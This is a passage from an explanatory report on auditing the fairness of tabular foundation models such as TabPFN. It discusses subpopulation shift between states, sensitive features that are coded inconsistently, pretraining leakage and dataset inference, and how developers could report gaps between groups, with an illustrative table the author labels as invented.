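German Credit is small, with only 1,000 applicants. If a researcher sets aside a fifth of them for testing and they divide into two groups of 100, with about 70% selected in each, the margin of error for the gap in selection rates is plus or minus 13 percentage points. Most of the differences between models that researchers report on this dataset are far smaller.

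These three datasets are still useful for checking that a method runs and for comparing it with older work, but they are a poor basis for predicting how large a gap will be at a bank in 2026.

### Context rows from one state, applicants from another

A tabular foundation model makes it easy to reuse rows from elsewhere as context, so a lender opening a branch in a new state might start with rows from a state where it already operates. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested this with TabPFN-3 on the ACS income task in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Subpopulation shift means that the labelled rows and the new ones contain the same groups in different proportions.

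Unlike the groups used so far, Kim and colleagues' groups pair a sensitive feature with the label. For sex, this gives four groups: women with high incomes, women with low incomes, men with high incomes and men with low incomes. They take the mean and minimum of the model's accuracy across these groups, do the same for race, and average the two sets of results. With context rows from the same state, TabPFN had a mean group accuracy of 79.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 66.8%. With context rows from another state, these fell to 78.2% and 64.2%.

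Accuracy among women with high incomes is the true positive rate for women, and accuracy among women with low incomes is one minus the false positive rate for women. The mean counts all four groups equally, so it can differ from the model's overall accuracy. The gap between the mean and the minimum does not measure unequal treatment. Suppose a model is right for 60% of high earners and 95% of low earners, among both men and women. Its mean group accuracy is 77.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%, but its equalized odds difference is zero.

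The averages suggest that borrowing rows does little harm. The results for each state look quite different:

| Test state | Worst-group accuracy with its own context rows | With borrowed rows | Source of the borrowed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 77.0% | 61.6% | Arizona |
| Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | Massachusetts |
| Arizona | 59.9% | 59.1% | Michigan |

Massachusetts lost 15 points, Michigan gained 8 and Arizona hardly changed. The average fall of 2.6 points describes none of them. (The test sets also differ a little, because the within-state tests used a tenth of each state's table and the others used all of it.)

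Kim and colleagues do not give the accuracy for each of the four groups, so the cause is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the group with the lowest accuracy was usually high earners who were women or belonged to a racial minority. Incomes in Massachusetts are relatively high, so context rows from there would make the model more likely to predict a high income. That would help it identify high earners in Michigan, while context rows from Arizona would make it miss more high earners in Massachusetts.

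These results are not specific to TabPFN. XGBoost's worst-group accuracy was 66.1% within states and 64.3% across them, nearly the same as TabPFN-3.5's 67.1% and 64.3%.

A simulation in the same paper shows this cause in isolation. In loan terms, 90% of group A and 10% of group B repay in the labelled rows, but half of each group repay among the new applicants. One column in the table partly indicates the group, and another partly indicates repayment. TabPFN relied on the group column, which was correct given the labelled rows it had as context. Among the new applicants, its worst-group accuracy was about 31%, while the mean was about 66%. A lender that checked the model on held-out rows from the old population would not have detected this problem.

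The paper mainly proposes adapting the model by retraining a tiny part of it. One version of this method raised average worst-group accuracy within states from 66.8% to 71.1%, but the average again hides differences between states. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 points in Arizona and 8 in Michigan. In Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%, so a lender there would have been better off with the unadapted model.

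### Groups that do not line up

To audit one model on a hundred tables, someone has to choose the sensitive feature in each, and those choices affect the results.

The first obstacle is that tables name and code attributes differently. The ACS tables record sex as 1 or 2 and race as a number from 1 to 9, in columns called SEX and RAC1P, so software that searches for the word "female" would find nothing. Auditors must also merge the nine race codes into groups large enough to test, and they do this in different ways. Group definitions can differ even within a single project. Kenfack and colleagues split age at 25 in their paper, but the *Model Card* for their model, FairTFM, gives the median age as the dividing line. The median among working adults is probably closer to 40, so the two splits compare quite different groups of people.

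Columns with the same name can also carry different information. Adult's "relationship" column separates husbands from wives, but the one in the ACS income task has a single code for "husband/wife". Deleting the sex column therefore removes more of the information about sex from the ACS table than from Adult.

The public insurance task has a much stronger proxy for gender. One of its columns records whether a person gave birth in the past year. It is blank for all men and for anyone under 15 or over 50, so it reveals the gender of everyone between those ages. This probably explains why TabPFN could identify gender 91% of the time on that task in the experiments on context rows. Auditing a "model without gender" would therefore test very different things on the two ACS tasks.

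Some tables have no sensitive feature, or none that concerns people. Besides the census data, Kim and colleagues used a dataset of taxi rides, grouped by month, direction of travel and whether it was a weekday. They grouped online shopping sessions by type of traffic, type of visitor and whether it was a weekend. These are reasonable tests of robustness, but the paper's average over five benchmarks combines them with race and sex in Adult. Someone looking for evidence about discrimination has to look at the results for each benchmark separately.

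### Tables the model may already have seen

Results on a public test set can also be misleading if the developer used that set in pretraining. A model pretrained on Adult, including its labels, may predict more accurately there than on a bank's private records. Because accuracy affects selection rates, the model's demographic parity difference may also not be the same on the bank's records as on Adult.

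Models trained only on artificial tables avoid the problem, but it can be hard to tell which models those are. On the model card for TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs writes that the model is free from leakage because its training data were purely synthetic. According to the same card, the default classifier is a version that the company fine-tuned on real data. Users have to select another file to get the classifier trained only on synthetic data. The earlier argument that a model pretrained on artificial tables cannot have learned associations about women or ethnic groups therefore does not strictly apply to the default classifier.

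The fine-tuning used 43 real tables from the websites OpenML and Kaggle, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). The company removed tables that overlapped with its internal benchmarks and with TabArena, a public benchmark of accuracy. This keeps the overlap from inflating its accuracy results on those benchmarks, but a dataset used in a fairness test could still be among the 43. Prior Labs publishes the list, so an auditor can check it before choosing a test set.

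Where no list exists, an auditor can try dataset inference, which looks for signs in a model's behaviour that a particular table was part of its training. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, developed the first version for this kind of model. It needs only the ability to send tables to the model and read its predictions:

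1. The auditor gives the model the suspect table in many altered forms. One form leaves out the context rows altogether. Another copies query rows into the context with wrong labels. A model that remembers the table may still get some answers right.
2. The auditor measures properties of the predictions, such as confidence and error, and how they change as the alterations get stronger. This gives up to 678 numbers, which serve as the table's fingerprint.
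3. The auditor repeats this with tables that the developer cannot have used, such as unpublished or freshly generated ones.
4. If the suspect table's fingerprint is unusual compared with the others, that is evidence that the model has seen it.

Suppose the auditor has $n$ known tables, and $k$ of them look at least as unusual as the suspect. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

If none of 99 known tables is as unusual as the suspect table, the p-value is 0.01. But a table can also look unusual for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Wahdany and colleagues therefore repeated every test on a model that had certainly not seen the tables, and counted only the excess over that model's result as evidence.

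They also tested an easier version for developers, who know which tables they used and can train a classifier to recognize the fingerprints. The results below are AUCs, which here measure the chance that a table from the pretraining data looks more suspicious than one from outside it. The figures in brackets are for the model that had not seen the tables.

| Model | Pretraining tables | Outside auditor | Developer |
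|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real | 0.65 (0.44) | 0.99 (0.69) |
| TabDPT | 123 real | 0.58 (0.47) | 0.70 (0.61) |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | artificial, then 43 real | 0.57 (0.58) | 0.54 (0.56) |
| nanoTabPFN | 690,000 artificial | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.54 (0.50) |

The developer's version works almost perfectly on SAP-RPT-1-OSS. When Wahdany and colleagues retrained the small nanoTabPFN on real tables, the AUC rose to 0.92. Enlarging the model to the size of SAP-RPT-1-OSS without real data made no difference. Apparently, training on real tables leaves a trace that is usually absent after training on artificial ones.

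An outside fairness auditor faces the harder version of this detection task, and an AUC of 0.65 is too low to establish whether a model was trained on Adult. The method found no evidence of exposure for Real-TabPFN-2.5, even though the 43 tables were definitely in its training data. A negative result therefore does not show that a test set is new to the model, and a published list of training tables is much more useful. The study measured only whether the tables could be detected, and how much prior exposure changes a gap between groups remains untested.

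### A fairness score without a test

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scores 45 models for use in healthcare on six qualities, including fairness. The fairness score has three components: whether precision is the same across groups, whether the model amplifies bias in its data, and whether it works equally well for combined groups such as older women.

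These definitions describe measurements, but Lotfian Delouee and colleagues scored the models from published descriptions without running them. Every model starts with 10 points on each component and loses one point if the literature does not document the matching design property, such as a mechanism for equalizing precision. They acknowledge that they did not test the models and leave that to future work.

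The fairness score is almost uninformative because of how it is calculated. Only one property affects each component, so a model can never score below 90%. All eight of the top-ranked models, including TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and TabDPT, have this minimum score. A model that refused every woman would also score 90% if nobody had documented a fairness mechanism for it.

Such scores can also change when the models haven't. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues first based their scores on each developer's own paper, and TabPFNv2 ranked first for both of their medical examples. When they switched to independent literature, it dropped to twelfth in one and seventeenth in the other. The framework may help a hospital list its requirements, but its fairness column provides no information about the hospital's own patients.

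### What the developer and the user can each check

The developer has the weights, the pretraining records and the computing power to test hundreds of tables, but not the user's context rows. The user has those rows and knows, or can find out, how the labels were produced, but a small lender or hospital department may have no one who has run a fairness audit.

Prior Labs addresses this in one sentence on the TabPFN-2.5 card, advising that in high-risk uses, users "should ensure that the labelled data is free of biases". It is sensible to give this responsibility to the party with access to the data. But a user often can't tell from the table whether its labels are biased, as with the managers' ratings, and would still need to measure the gaps even if the labels were sound. The card lists accuracy benchmarks but includes no results by group and no suggested tests.

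According to the card, the free licence permits internal evaluation but not "competitive benchmarking for procurement". A bank may therefore need a commercial licence to compare the group gaps of several models before buying one.

FairTFM's card is more specific. It lists the sensitive features that the researchers evaluated and warns that the released versions handle only two groups and two outcomes, and that the model does not directly address combinations of features, such as race and gender together. The software includes a function that calculates fairness measures on the user's own rows. But FairTFM is a research model built for fairness, so its developers had an obvious reason to cover the subject. The card also reports no measured gaps. It describes the model as suitable where the sensitive feature is known at prediction time, although Kenfack and colleagues designed it to work without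 that information.

Because neither the developer nor the user can do the other's part of an audit, a more useful division of labour would have the developer publish group gaps on many tables, identify the exact version it tested, and list any real tables in its training data. The developer could also supply a tool that repeats the same measurements on a user's table. The user would then run the tool with the context rows they intend to deploy and check where the table's labels came from.

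### Reporting gaps over many tables

A developer could present results for a hundred tables in the format below, which combines ideas from the studies above and is not an established standard. For each task, it gives the difference in base rates, the model's gap in selection rates, the gap of a simple reference model on the same rows, and a confidence interval. All the figures are invented. Differences and gaps are group A's rate minus group B's, and the number of people shown is per group.

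| Task | People per group | Base-rate gap | Logistic regression's gap | Foundation model's gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hospital readmission | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| High income | 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job interviews | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Scholarships | 60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
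| Benefit checks | 1,000 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |

The foundation model's average absolute gap is 0.105. Most comparisons would lead with that average, but it hides the job-interview gap, the one result that needs urgent attention. The job-interview gap is five times the base-rate gap and almost four times the gap for logistic regression. Something about the foundation model, or how it uses those context rows, is producing a difference that the labels do not explain. The largest gap is for high income, but it is close to the difference in base rates, and logistic regression has nearly the same gap. The scholarship result is too uncertain to interpret.

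Keeping the sign of each gap also matters. In the benefit checks, group B is selected for investigation at a higher rate. A table of absolute gaps would not show which group has the higher rate, and the auditor has to note separately that being selected means being investigated.

Comparing the foundation model with a reference model separates its unusual behavior from what any model would do with the same rows. The reference model should use the same columns and select the same share of people. A foundation model that matches it may still be unfair, because both models will reproduce any bias in the labels. The developer should also report accuracy alongside the accuracy of always predicting the same outcome.

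Scoring the same people with both models makes the estimated difference between their gaps more precise, as in the earlier comparison of old and new context rows. For job interviews the difference is 0.11. Suppose that in group B the foundation model rejects 130 people whom logistic regression selects, and selects 20 whom logistic regression rejects. Suppose also that in group A each model selects 20 people whom the other rejects. The 95% interval for the difference is then 0.08 to 0.14.

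With a hundred tasks, nobody will read every row. The developer can plot these differences as a distribution and state the median, the 95th percentile and the worst case, with the full table available for anyone who wants it. The plot will look somewhat too wide, because each difference includes chance variation. If the errors are independent of the true values, then

$$\text{variance of measured differences} = \text{variance of true differences} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

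If the measured differences have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the typical standard error is 0.03, the true differences have a standard deviation of about 0.026. The worst result is also partly due to chance because it was picked from many tests, so the developer should repeat that test on new people before drawing conclusions.

If the developer had tested 99 tables and a new user's table were a random draw from the same population, the chance that the user's difference would exceed all 99 would be 1 in 100. But public datasets are not a random sample of the tables that banks and hospitals use, and many of them are closely related. The 120 ACS tasks in Kenfack and colleagues' comparison all come from one survey in one year, and the same people appear in several tasks. These tasks therefore contain much less information about a private loan book than 120 unrelated tables would.

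The distribution is more useful for interpreting the user's own audit. If the developer's 95th percentile is 0.05, a lender that measures a difference of 0.02 between the foundation model and logistic regression on its own applicants can see that this is ordinary. If it measures 0.12, it has good reason to examine its context rows before it approves or refuses anyone.
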